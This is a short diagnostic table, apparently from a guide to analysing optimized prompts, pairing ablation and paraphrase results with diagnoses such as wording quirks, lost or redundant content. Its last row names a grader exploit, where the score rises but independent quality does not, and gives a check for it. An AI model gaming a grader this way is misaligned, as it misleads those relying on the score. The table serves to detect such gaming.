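| Paraphrases lose the gain on the original reader but not on a second | Wording quirk of the original reader | Replace the words with the highest attribution scores |
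| Paraphrases lose the gain on both readers | Lost content | Restore the missing content in new words; if that fails, suspect a shared quirk |
| Deleting single parts costs little, but deleting several together costs most of the gain | Redundant content | Delete all statements of the same instruction |
| The score rises, but independent quality does not | An exploit of the grader | Delete the suspect instructions and compare both scores |
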